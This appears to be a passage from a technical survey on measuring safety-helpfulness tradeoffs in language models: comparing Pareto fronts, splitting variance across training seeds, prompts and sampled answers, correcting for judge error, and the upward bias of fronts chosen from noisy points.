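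*Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) reports that its method improved hypervolume by 68.8% over the best baseline on a task with helpfulness and harmlessness as the two objectives. A percentage improvement like this also cannot show on its own whether the baseline had any setting that the new method failed to cover.

The percentage difference in hypervolume also depends on the reference point. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), another comparison of alignment methods, sets each coordinate of the reference point by taking the lowest value that any method reached on that axis and subtracting a tenth of the range. For A and B this gives (57, 54.8), and A's hypervolume is then 34% higher than B's. With a reference point of (50, 50) it is 15% higher, and with (0, 0) it is 0.2% lower.

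### Units and margins

Epsilon gives a point of safety and a point of helpfulness equal weight, because it takes the larger of the shortfalls on the two axes. Weighting them equally is a value judgement even if both axes are percentages. If one axis is a refusal rate and the other a reward model's score, the size of epsilon depends on an arbitrary choice of units.

Rescaling an axis never changes the sign of epsilon, so it cannot affect whether A is better than B. But it can change which of two crossing fronts appears closer to covering the other. Suppose a developer values one point of helpfulness as much as three points of safety, and multiplies all helpfulness scores by 3. A then needs 15 to cover B, and B still needs 10 to cover A, so the order reverses. Rescaling does not change coverage, which depends only on dominance.

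The multiplicative epsilon is the factor by which A's scores must rise for A to cover B. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) notes that it allows larger deviations on objectives with larger values. For rates, the result depends on whether the evaluator counts successes or failures. Raising safety from 98% to 99% multiplies it by about 1.01, but halves the harmful compliance rate. The additive difference is one percentage point either way.

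This also makes additive epsilon convenient as a margin. If ε(A, B) is at most δ, then for every setting of B there is a setting of A that is no more than δ points worse on either axis. In the work of Joad and colleagues, the steering front from incomplete requests covers the front from requests beyond the model's abilities after a shift of 1 point, while the reverse takes a shift of 5. Anyone willing to ignore a one-point difference therefore has no reason to keep the vector from requests beyond the model's abilities.

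The two axes can have different margins. Suppose a developer would accept a loss of 1 point of safety or 5 points of helpfulness. Dividing each score by its margin before calculating epsilon makes the margin 1 on both axes. For the example fronts, ε(A, B) is then exactly 1, so A covers B within the developer's margins. ε(B, A) is 2.2, so B does not cover A.

Small tolerances can add up over several comparisons. If A falls short of B by at most 2 points, and B falls short of C by at most 2, then A can fall short of C by as much as 4. In general, ε(A, C) ≤ ε(A, B) + ε(B, C). A developer who accepts each new version of a model because it is within 2 points of the previous one could lose 10 points over five versions. Comparing every version with the same original front prevents this.

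A margin can also make a claim of superiority stricter. Requiring ε(A, B) ≤ −δ means that every setting of B has a setting of A that beats it by at least δ on both axes. A weaker standard requires ε(A, B) ≤ 0 and ε(B, A) ≥ δ, which means that A covers all of B and B falls short of at least one setting of A by δ or more. If B lacked its third point, the two fronts would meet the first standard for δ = 1 and the second for δ = 11. Statistical tests can use the same margins if the evaluator sets the margins before seeing the results.

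### One noisy point can reverse the verdict

Suppose B's third setting had a measured helpfulness of 85% instead of 90%, a difference of five answers on 100 harmless prompts. A's point (70, 85) would then cover it. ε(A, B) would fall to 0, C(A, B) would rise to 1 and V(B, A) would fall to 0, so all three scores would show that A is better. The result always changes on all three scores together because they test the same relation, so their agreement adds no evidence.

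If one score of one setting is wrong by 5 points, epsilon changes by at most 5 points. Even a tiny error can change coverage by one setting's full share, here one third. The effect on binary hypervolume depends on how much area lies between the affected setting and its neighbours.

Noise is also more likely to change the verdict when the other front has more settings, because a single uncovered point is enough to prevent A from being judged better. Suppose A truly covers all ten settings of another front, but noise gives each setting an independent 5% chance of appearing uncovered. At least one will then appear uncovered about 40% of the time. Testing a method at more settings can therefore make it harder to beat, even when the additional settings are no better than the others.

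## Noise from training seeds, prompts and sampled answers

A measured safety rate would change if the evaluator drew other prompts, sampled other answers or trained the model again. Judges also add errors. Whether each kind of variation counts as error depends on what the evaluator wants to claim.

### Claims about a model and claims about a recipe

A claim that one training method gives a better tradeoff than another should still hold when someone else repeats the training with a different *seed*, the number that fixes random choices such as the initial weights and the order of the training examples. A company choosing between two finished models can ignore variation between training runs, because it will deploy exactly those weights.

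| Claim | Noise that counts |
|---|---|
| This model is safer on these particular prompts | sampled answers |
| This model is safer on prompts of this kind | sampled answers and the choice of prompts |
| This recipe produces safer models | sampled answers, the choice of prompts and the training run |

People rarely want the narrowest claim, which covers only the questions tested. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares this case to a driving test with a published list of questions, where only those questions matter.

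Results from one model per recipe are easily mistaken for results about the recipes. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports making this mistake in its own earlier comparisons, which assumed that a second run of the same recipe would return the same score. Its 1,000-question benchmark implied a sampling error of ±3.4 percentage points, but changing only the seed showed that variation from training was roughly twice as large. The benchmark did not measure safety, but any comparison of recipes from single runs makes the same assumption. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) avoids this assumption by giving two intervals for each result. The first holds the three training seeds fixed. The second also resamples the seeds and is wider, but it still rests on only three.

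Most alignment methods begin with a pretrained model that someone else has released. If every run starts from the same pretrained model, the spread between runs supports a claim only about the method applied to that model. Showing that the method works in general also requires runs from several pretrained models.

### The variance of a mean score

Take one finished model and score each answer 1 if it is safe and 0 if it is not. Let p be the probability that the model answers a given prompt safely. The *law of total variance* splits the variance of a single score, for a random prompt and a random answer, into two parts:

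variance of a score = variance of p across prompts + average of p(1 − p) across prompts

The variance of p is prompt noise, which arises because some prompts are harder than others. The average of p(1 − p) is answer noise, which arises because the model can give different answers to the same prompt. Wang calls them "data" and "prediction" noise.

Suppose a model always answers half of the harmful prompts safely and answers each of the others safely 60% of the time. Its safety rate is 80%. In squared percentage points, the prompt variance is 400 and the answer variance is 1,200. They add up to 1,600 because any yes-or-no score with a mean of 80% has a variance of 80 × 20. With N prompts and K independent answers to each, the variance of the measured safety rate is (400 + 1,200/K)/N.

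For a claim about a recipe, we add training runs. Write the score for answer k of run r to prompt i as a sum of independent terms:

score = overall mean + effect of run r + effect of prompt i + effect of run r on prompt i + answer noise

The fourth term is an *interaction*. It allows two runs with equal average safety to fail on different prompts. Call the variances of the four random terms T (training run), P (prompt), Q (run and prompt together) and W (answers). If R runs all answer the same N prompts K times each, the mean score has the variance

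T/R + P/N + Q/(RN) + W/(RNK)

This is an instance of a more general formula, which divides each variance by the number of independent draws in the average. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, also extends the formula to prompt wordings and judges.

To see what each kind of extra data does, let T = 9, P = 300, Q = 100 and W = 1,200. Within a single run, the prompt variance is P + Q = 400, as in the example above. The last three designs in the table all collect 1,000 answers.

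| Runs | Prompts | Answers per prompt | Variance | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 9 + 3 + 1 + 12 = 25 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 9 + 3 + 1 + 1.2 = 14.2 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 9 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 1.2 = 10.6 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 100 | 1 | 0.9 + 3 + 0.1 + 1.2 = 5.2 | 2.3 |

Extra answers shrink only W. Extra prompts also shrink P and Q, so for a fixed number of answers from one model, new prompts are better than repeated ones. Neither affects T, so with one run the standard error for the recipe cannot fall below 3 points, however many prompts are used. Extra runs shrink everything except P, but they are usually the most expensive data to collect.

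Adding prompts cannot average out training noise, because a training seed affects many prompts at once. Wang notes that errors from sampling seeds are independent across prompts, unlike errors from training seeds. For example, a run that happens to refuse more readily will do so throughout the benchmark.

An evaluator also cannot estimate T from a single run. An interval computed from the prompts alone narrows as prompts are added, but its centre may be several points from the recipe's mean. In Messing's simulations, when an interval leaves out variation from prompt wording and judge choice, its actual coverage falls further below 95% as the number of items grows.

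### Why both recipes should answer the same prompts

The variance of a difference between two mean scores is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

If the recipes answer separate sets of prompts, the covariance between their scores is zero, and one recipe may look safer because it received easier prompts. If they answer the same prompts, a hard prompt lowers both scores, and much of its effect cancels in the difference. When each recipe answers N prompts and has prompt variance P, sharing prompts reduces their contribution to the variance of the difference from 2P/N to 2(1 − ρ)P/N, where ρ is the correlation between the prompt effects in the two recipes.

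Suppose ρ = 1 in the example. With ten runs of each recipe and 100 prompts, sharing the prompts lowers the standard error of the difference from 3.2 to 2.1 points. With one run of each recipe and 1,000 prompts, sharing them lowers it only from 4.6 to 4.5, because nearly all of the remaining error comes from training.

For finished models, the gain can be large. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Two models that each solve about half of the problems must differ in accuracy by about 11 percentage points to reach the usual 5% significance level if the analysis ignores that they faced the same problems. Comparing them problem by problem lowers this to about 8 points, and also averaging many answers per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4. Averaging helps more after pairing because pairing cancels most of the prompt noise but leaves the answer noise. Wang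 measured this on tests of correctness, so the proportions may not hold for refusals.

### How much the training run changes safety

The largest study of this question is *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, by Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026). They started from 75 pretrained models with 1 billion parameters each, made from 25 training datasets with three pretraining seeds per dataset. They gave every model the same safety training twice, with two seeds that changed only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. These prompts disguise a harmful request to get past a model's refusals. Chang, Kuo and colleagues recorded how often the model failed to refuse, which they call its *vulnerability*.

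Mean vulnerability, corrected for the judge's tendency to miss refusals, varied across the 150 models for three reasons:

| Source | Share of variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 49% | 12% to 70% |
| Pretraining run | 32% | 16% to 59% |
| Post-training seed | 19% | 11% to 37% |

About half of the differences between these models therefore did not come from their recipes. The intervals are too wide to establish that the recipe matters more than the pretraining run. The shares also depend on the choice of recipes. All 25 had the same safety training and differed only in pretraining data, so the recipe's share could be larger among recipes with very different safety training.

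Estimating a recipe's mean vulnerability from a single model gave a standard error of 3.44 points, about as large as the standard deviation of 3.5 points between recipe means. When Chang and colleagues compared two recipes using one model from each, the recipes ranked in the opposite order from their six-model means in 23.4% of cases. This is close to the 25% expected if true differences and errors are both normally distributed with equal spread.

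With three pretraining runs and one post-training seed each, the standard error fell to 1.99 points. Three post-training seeds on a single pretraining run would leave it at about 3.0 points. On the uncorrected labels behind these standard errors, the pretraining run accounts for 31% of the variance and the post-training seed for 18%, and the extra seeds would divide only the smaller part by three. Post-training seeds take much less compute than pretraining runs, but they cannot average out the variation between pretraining runs.

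Chang and colleagues also measured the interaction between runs and prompts by correlating the vulnerability of pairs of models across prompts, after correcting for answer noise. The average correlation was 0.984 for two models from the same pretraining run, 0.811 for two from different runs of the same recipe, and 0.779 for two from different recipes. Knowing the recipe therefore does little to help predict which jailbreaks will work. The most effective of 91 attack templates was the same for both models in 67% of pairs from the same pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs of the same recipe.

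The figure of 0.779 also implies that testing two models from different recipes on the same jailbreaks would remove about 78% of the prompt variance from their difference, if their vulnerabilities are equally spread.

Pretraining runs with the same seed can still produce different models. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed, and small differences in how graphics processors carry out calculations made the runs diverge. After safety training, the models had an average correlation of 0.844 across repetitions, compared with 0.814 for different seeds of the same recipe. Matching pretraining seeds therefore does not cancel training noise in the way that sharing prompts cancels prompt noise.

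Fine-tuning an existing model takes less compute than training one from scratch, so more studies vary its seed. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two general-purpose datasets with the safety questions removed. They used five seeds for each combination of model and dataset, and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. They measured the fraction of 440 unsafe requests that each saved model fulfilled. Results differed most between seeds for Llama after four passes through one dataset, where one seed gave 0.73 and another gave 0.82.

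Some of that 9-point gap may come from sampled answers. With 440 requests and scores near 0.78, sampling answers adds a standard error of at most 2 points, and five measurements with that error would span less than 5 points on average. The gap is also the widest among 20 combinations of model, dataset and number of passes, so two runs usually differ by less. Still, anyone who trained each recipe once could have reported either number. Fine-tuning increased harmfulness in every case, so that conclusion holds despite the noise, but noise this large would matter when evaluating a proposed safeguard that improves the score by 5 points.

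Helpfulness may be noisier than safety. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom*, trained Qwen3-8B on its own answers so that it would refuse political manipulation while still discussing politics. They repeated three recipes with a second seed and compared the results after each of 12 passes through the data. These were the largest gaps between the two seeds:

| Measure | Largest gap (points) |
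|---|---|
| Refusal of safe prompts in XSTest | 8.0 |
| Refusal of harmless political prompts close to the boundary | 6.5 |
| Refusal of harmful political prompts | 4.1 |
| Refusal of harmful political prompts close to the boundary | 3.1 |
| Unsafe answers on three general benchmarks | 2.3 |

The two measures of over-refusal varied most between the two seeds. XSTest has only 250 safe prompts, so its gap of 8 points amounts to 20 prompts, and some of it could be noise in the sampled answers. Such noise is a weaker explanation for the other measure's gap of 6.5 points, which comes from 1,539 prompts. Which measure varies most also depends on when training stops. After the twelfth pass, harmful political prompts had the largest gap, at 4.1 points, compared with 3.2 points for XSTest. López-Ávila and colleagues call the exercise a sensitivity check and say that two seeds cannot give a robust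 estimate of variance.

In *Signal and Noise* (2025), Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues looked for an indicator of training noise that doesn't require repeated training runs. They trained ten 1-billion-parameter models with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between these runs also varied more between the last saved versions of a single run (R² = 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order). Anyone who keeps several late versions of a model can measure the variation between them without further training. This can show which benchmarks are likely to be unstable across training runs, but the correlation alone can't convert the standard deviation between saved versions into the standard deviation between runs. The experiment covered knowledge, mathematics and programming, so its results may not extend to refusals.

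### Refusals that change from one answer to the next

Even with fixed weights, a model may refuse a request on one attempt and comply on the next. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, with five sampling seeds at each of four *temperatures*. A higher temperature makes a model choose less probable words more often. A judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label.

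That range combines the effects of seed and temperature. With the temperature fixed at 1.0, changing only the seed altered the label on 12.6% to 23.6% of prompts. At temperature 0, where the model always takes the most probable next word, the label still changed on 4.9% to 12.0% of prompts. Larsen attributes this to small differences in computation and to the judge, which sometimes gave identical answers different labels.

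These percentages overstate the effect on a safety rate. A prompt counts as unstable if even one answer receives a different label, so the share can only grow as the evaluator samples more answers. Label changes also partly cancel in an average. Suppose a model has an even chance of answering safely on 20% of prompts and never varies on the rest. Answer noise then adds a standard error of 0.8 points to a safety rate from 876 prompts, or 2.2 points with 100 prompts. Both are smaller than the 3.44 points that separated single models from their recipe's mean in the work of Chang and colleagues, and sampling more answers per prompt can reduce them.

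Answer noise matters more when each prompt's result is important, as in a list of requests that a developer needs to fix. For Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1.0, Larsen found that a single answer matched the result of repeated sampling on only 90.3% of prompts.

Testing at temperature 0 reduces answer noise, but Messing points out that it hides uncertainty instead of removing it, because a model that is almost undecided still gives the same answer each time. The choice of temperature can also change the average result. In Fraser and colleagues' experiments, the Llama models were more harmful on average at temperature 0.7 than at 0. A deployer who will use 0.7 should therefore test at 0.7 and average over several answers.

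### Correlated errors on the two axes

Each point on a front has two scores, and their errors can be related. Chang and colleagues collected a clear example while checking their training procedure, when they ran the last stage of safety training on the same model with three different seeds. Here, safety is the share of jailbreak prompts that the model refuses, and helpfulness is the share of harmless OR-Bench prompts that it does not refuse.

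| Seed | Safety | Helpfulness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 55.6 | 62.7 | 118.3 |
| Second | 49.9 | 70.3 | 120.2 |
| Third | 50.9 | 69.1 | 120.0 |

The three models differed only in seed, but the safer ones were less helpful, so no point dominates another. On a plot, the points could be mistaken for three settings of a control. Running the first seed again changed safety by 1.6 points and helpfulness by 0.6, so most of the spread came from the change of seed.

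One explanation is that training changes a general tendency to refuse. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) followed the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B as it learned to refuse toxic prompts. Refusal also spread to harmless prompts that the model represented in a similar way. Early and midway through training, the model refused ordinary prompts with a probability of about 10%. A seed that leads to slightly stronger refusal would both raise safety and lower helpfulness.

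Runs can also differ in how well they tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, which raises or lowers both scores. Let t be a run's random deviation in its tendency to refuse and d its deviation in telling prompts apart. In suitable units,

safety error = d + t

helpfulness error = d − t

If t and d are independent, the covariance of the two errors is Var(d) − Var(t). If we repeat training many times at one setting and plot the results, the points form a cloud around the setting's true position. When the tendency to refuse varies more, the cloud is a tilted ellipse that runs from upper left to lower right, in the same direction as the front. When the ability to tell prompts apart varies more, the cloud tilts the other way.

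In the example with three seeds, safety has a standard deviation of 3.0 points and helpfulness 4.1, with a correlation close to −1. Their sum has a standard deviation of 1.0 and their difference 7.1, so changing the seed mostly moved the model along the tradeoff and had much less effect on how good the tradeoff was. Three points are too few to establish the exact correlation, but they show why separate error bars can mislead. The two error bars suggest a rectangle of plausible positions, including corners where both scores are high or both are low. Those corners are very unlikely when the correlation is strongly negative.

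The correlation also changes the chance of attaining a goal, which requires both scores to be high enough in the same run. Suppose a setting's true scores lie exactly at the two minimum levels and its errors are normally distributed. Each level then has a 50% chance of being met. The chance that a run meets both is

1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π)

where ρ is now the correlation between the safety and helpfulness errors. This gives 25% for ρ = 0, 17% for ρ = −0.5 and 0% for ρ = −1. Multiplying the two separate chances would give 25% each time.

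Prompts and sampled answers usually do not tilt the cloud of scores, because the harmful and harmless prompts are drawn and answered separately, which makes their errors independent across the axes. Only the training run contributes to the covariance, which falls in proportion to 1/R. If an evaluator had tested each of the three seeds with 100 new prompts per axis and one answer per prompt, the added noise would have weakened the expected correlation from nearly −1 to about −0.3. A small benchmark can therefore hide the tilt. Adding prompts shrinks the cloud and makes it narrower relative to its length, until only the training noise remains.

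Sometimes the same source of noise affects both the safety and helpfulness scores. López-Ávila and colleagues built harmful and harmless prompts in pairs on the same topic, so an unusual topic could affect both scores. If a judge scores the same answer for safety and helpfulness, as in OpenAI's safe-completion training, sampling a different answer changes both scores.

Errors can also be related across settings. In a steering experiment, all settings use the same trained weights, so the error from that training run affects every point and can shift the whole front. A curve with four steering strengths has four points but only one training run. If each point comes from its own training run, as in the work of Kim and colleagues, the errors are separate and the curve can look jagged. To learn how much a recipe's front varies, an evaluator has to repeat the training and measure every setting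 again.

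## Errors made by the judge

Repeating the training or adding prompts doesn't remove the judge's errors, because the same judge labels every answer. If it mistakes careful refusals for harmful help, it will do so in every run.

### Inconsistency and systematic error

A judge is inconsistent if it gives the same answer different labels on different attempts. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found this inconsistency in language models used as safety judges. It makes a measured rate fluctuate, but the fluctuation shrinks as the judge labels more answers. A judge makes a systematic error if it tends to mislabel certain answers the same way each time. This shifts the measured rate, and adding prompts doesn't reduce the shift. If the error affects every setting, it moves the whole front.

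A consistent judge can still be badly wrong. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used Gemma 4 31B to check the reasoning of two smaller models on multiple-choice questions. Gemma's labels varied so little in preliminary tests that Fiedler ran it only once, yet on biology questions it accepted more than half of one model's wrong answers.

Random errors can also shift an average when harm is rare. Suppose that 2% of answers are harmful and the judge reverses each label with a probability of 5%. The measured rate of harmful answers will be 6.8% on average, because there are 49 times as many safe answers to mislabel as harmful ones. A majority vote over three independent judgements of each answer would reduce the measured rate to 2.7%, but voting doesn't help with errors that the judge repeats every time.

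### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Two numbers describe how well a judge recognises harmful answers. *Sensitivity* is the probability that it labels a harmful answer as harmful, and *specificity* is the probability that it labels a safe answer as safe. Let θ be the true harmful compliance rate and p the rate that the judge reports on average. The judge reports the harmful answers that it catches and the safe answers that it mislabels:

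p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Collecting the terms with θ gives

p = (1 − specificity) + J × θ, where J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / J

This is the *Rogan-Gladen correction*, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. J, known as Youden's index, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose labels are unrelated to the truth.

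Suppose a judge with a specificity of 0.98 reports 5% harmful compliance. If its sensitivity is 0.8, the corrected rate is 0.03/0.78 = 3.8%, or about 385 harmful answers out of 10,000. The judge flags 308 of these and 192 of the safe answers, for a total of 500. If its sensitivity is 0.6, the corrected rate is 0.03/0.58 = 5.2%. Two models with the same reported rate can therefore differ in safety if the judge misses a larger share of harmful answers in one model's style of writing.

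The style of an answer can change a judge's sensitivity. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) tested four safety judges on 100 answers, half of them harmful, before and after another model rewrote them as stories. The HarmBench judge's sensitivity fell from 0.88 to 0.64, although human labels of the rewritten answers matched those of the originals.

On the original answers, the four judges had specificities between 0.78 and 0.90. A judge with a specificity of 0.88 will report 12% harmful compliance for a model that never gives a harmful answer. If it reports 5%, the correction gives a negative rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applies the correction to a different task, replaces negative results with zero. A result far below zero can also mean that the answers used to measure specificity differed from those in the test.

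### Uncertainty in the calibration labels

Sensitivity and specificity come from a *calibration set*, a collection of answers that both people and the judge have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that includes the sampling error of these labels. If the judge labels n test answers, and the calibration set has m₁ harmful and m₀ safe answers, the corrected rate has approximately the variance

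[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁ ] / J²

The three terms in the brackets come from the test answers, the specificity estimate and the sensitivity estimate. Dividing by J² makes all three larger when the judge is poor. Lee and colleagues also add one success and one failure to each calibration count, which makes the interval more reliable for small samples. In a simulation of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, using 1,000 test answers and 200 calibration answers, their intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals based on the uncorrected rate almost never did, except at a few values of the true rate.

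In the example with a sensitivity of 0.8, suppose the 5% comes from 1,000 answers and the calibration set has 100 answers of each kind. The uncorrected 95% interval runs from 3.6% to 6.4%. The corrected one runs from about 0% to 7.7%, with a standard error of 1.9 points. Most of this uncertainty comes from estimating specificity, because nearly all the test answers are safe and a small change in specificity affects many labels. Unlimited prompts would lower the standard error only to 1.7 points. Using the same number of calibration labels but about six safe answers for every harmful one, as Lee and colleagues' rule implies here, would lower it from 1.9 to 1.6 points.

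An evaluator could also skip the judge and have people label a random sample of 200 of the model's answers, which would estimate the model's rate with a standard error of 1.4 points. Lee and colleagues likewise found that none of seven judges was accurate enough to beat the same number of human labels on Chatbot Arena, a benchmark of human preferences between answers. A judge saves more work when one calibration set is used for many settings, but then the judge's error rates have to be the same at all of them.

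### When a shared judge cancels out

A judge's errors can bias a comparison even when the same judge labels both methods, though evaluators often argue otherwise. Crayton (2026) shows in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* that the reported difference between the methods is correct on average exactly when the share of all answers that the judge wrongly flags, minus the share that it wrongly fails to flag, is the same for both methods.

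If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for both systems being compared, the reported difference between their rates is J times the true difference, where J = sensitivity + specificity − 1. This follows from p = (1 − specificity) + J × θ, where p is the reported rate and θ is the true rate. The direction of the difference is right if J is positive, but its size is right only if the judge is perfect or there is no true difference.

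The direction is enough to decide whether one front is better than another. In percent,

reported safety = J × true safety + 100 × (1 − sensitivity)

so if the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity at every setting of both fronts, and J is positive, the reported scores keep the order of the true ones. The same holds for helpfulness. Every dominance relation then survives on average, although smaller differences are easier for noise to reverse. Margins do not survive. With J = 0.78, a true lead of 2 points appears as 1.6.

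The argument fails when the judge's error rates depend on the method. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two systems both produce harmful answers 50% of the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet it reports 46% for one and 60% for the other. These figures imply a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.84 for the first system, and 0.90 and 0.70 for the second. The paper also cites a real case from an earlier jailbreaking study, in which two kinds of judge often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for harm but rarely made this mistake with other models.

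Correcting both methods with one shared calibration cannot solve this problem, because it applies the same increasing function to both and so preserves their order. It also divides the false difference by J, which enlarges it. In the example, correcting both systems with the first system's error rates gives 50% and 73%. J is 0.6 for both systems, so detecting the problem requires comparing sensitivity and specificity separately.

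### When corrected comparisons become unstable

Fiedler measured how large the damage can be by comparing Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on questions with known answers. The table gives Gemma's lead in percentage points when Mistral Large was the judge, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Estimate | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | 4.8 | 0.3 |
| Uncorrected | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
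| Corrected with Qwen's error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) |
| PPI++ | 14.2 (9.0 to 19.5) | −0.7 (−5.0 to 3.4) |

In biology, J was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. The shared correction made a wrong result worse, and its interval still excluded zero. Separate corrections gave an interval too wide to use. In mathematics, J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, which was not a statistically significant difference, but the shared correction still produced a false lead for Qwen. Fiedler therefore treats a low J, or a J that differs between models, as a warning, but does not take good values as proof that a comparison is safe.

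PPI++ starts from the model's human-labelled rate on the calibration set. It adds a multiple of the judge's rate on the test answers minus its rate on the calibration answers. PPI++ chooses the multiple that minimises the variance of the estimate, so for a poor judge the multiple is close to zero and the estimate relies on the human labels. In biology, the PPI++ estimate of the lead had the right direction but was too large.

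Reusing an old calibration for a new model is risky too, because the judge's error rates may have changed. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) compared successive versions of coding agents whose work could be checked by running tests. Correcting the judge's scores for the new version with the old version's error rates raised the error of the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

### Calibrating each axis, model and setting

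The judge has to recognise harm on the safety axis and refusals on the helpfulness axis. The same formula corrects the over-refusal rate, with "refusal" in place of "harmful", but the judge's error rates have to be measured on harmless prompts. Harm seems harder to judge than refusal, since Al Hasan and Biswas found that two judges ranked models almost identically on over-refusal but not on harmful compliance.

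Joad and colleagues checked their refusal judge, WildGuard, against three human annotators on XSTest. It matched the annotators on 96.3% of the answers where all three agreed, but matched the majority on only 89.5% of all answers. The correction needs sensitivity and specificity separately, and an agreement rate combines them in one number. The evaluator also has to decide in advance how to label answers on which the annotators disagree.

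Each model needs its own check of the judge's error rates, even if those rates don't depend on which model answered a given prompt. Li shows that the overall error rates can still differ when models succeed on different tasks, because some tasks are harder to judge. This is likely to matter here, since even models trained with the same recipe often fail on different jailbreaks.

A judge's error rates can also change along a single curve. *SARSteer* (2025), which steers audio-language models towards refusal, compared a judge with human annotators on 500 answers. The judge missed 3 of the 186 unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones. All 43 were clear refusals followed by related but harmless content, such as an explanation of the danger. If stronger steering makes these answers more common, the judge's specificity will fall along the curve. *SARSteer* argues that its reported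 attack success rates are upper bounds on the true ones, but upper bounds for two methods don't show which method is safer.

A good overall score can hide changes in a judge's error rates between settings. Crayton studied an automatic scorer for false claims about invented films, cities and scientists under six prompt conditions. Its pooled F1, a common accuracy score with a maximum of 1, was 0.916, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3%. With only 48 answers per condition, this range could be due to chance. A larger check on 300 matched cases gave stronger evidence. One prompt raised the rate of false claims by 9.3 points according to the scorer, but by only 2.3 according to a separate language model used as the reference. When Crayton corrected another comparison using the 48 answers per condition, the interval ran from −14.6 to 19.7 points. Checking a few dozen answers per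 setting can reveal a serious problem without providing enough data to correct it.

### Correcting a whole front

An evaluator can carry the correction through to the front as follows:

1. Draw calibration answers at random from every setting, separately for each axis, and have people label them without seeing the judge's labels. Checking only the flagged answers would not reveal what the judge missed.
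2. Estimate sensitivity and specificity for each setting. If there are too few labels, group the answers by style. Lee and colleagues suggest correcting short and long answers separately and then combining the results, which works across settings if the judge's error rates depend only on the group.
3. Correct both scores at every setting, including settings that look dominated, and only then remove the dominated points.
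4. Repeat the whole calculation in a bootstrap that redraws both the test data and the calibration labels. Settings that share a calibration set should share its redrawn error rates, because an error in these moves all of their points together.

The order in step 3 matters when the judge's error rates differ between settings. Suppose the judge's measured rate of harmful compliance is 6% at a weak steering strength and 8% at a strong one, and the strong setting is also less helpful. On these uncorrected rates, the strong setting is dominated. If sensitivity is 0.8 at both settings and specificity falls from 0.98 at the weak setting to 0.94 at the strong one, the corrected rates are 5.1% and 2.7%, so the strong setting is safer and belongs on the front.

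If the safety goal is fixed, the evaluator can convert it into a limit on the rate the judge reports, instead of correcting the reported rate. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) tests whether a model's true failure rate exceeds a chosen limit when the judge's error rates are estimated from a calibration set. If the goal is at least 96% safety, the true harmful compliance rate can be at most 4%. For a judge with a specificity of 0.98, the limit on the reported rate is then 5.1% if sensitivity is 0.8, but only 4.3% if it is 0.6. A reported rate of 5% would therefore meet the goal in the first case but not in the second.

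## Why a front chosen from noisy points looks too good

Even if the score at every setting is correct on average, the front made from those scores will be too good on average. A setting gets onto the front by scoring better than its competitors, and some settings do so only because they had easy prompts or lucky answers. Researchers in evolutionary optimisation call the difference between a measured score and the true one *overvaluation*. Shir, Roslund and colleagues (2011) warned in *Quantum Control Experiments as a Testbed for Evolutionary Multi-Objective Algorithms* that an algorithm that always keeps its best-looking solutions may systematically overvalue them.

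### The best of several equal settings

Suppose every setting of a method truly scores 80% for safety, and an evaluator tests each setting on its own 200 prompts. Each measured score then has a standard error of √(80 × 20/200) ≈ 2.8 points. The average of these scores is right, but the highest one is too high, and the excess grows with the number of settings:

| Settings tested | Average of the best score | Excess (points) |
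|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 0 |
| 2 | 81.6% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 83.3% | 3.3 |
| 20 | 85.3% | 5.3 |
| 50 | 86.4% | 6.4 |

If one method has 5 settings and another has 20, the second will seem to lead by 2 points even though the two are equally safe. Using four times as many prompts would cut the lead to 1 point.

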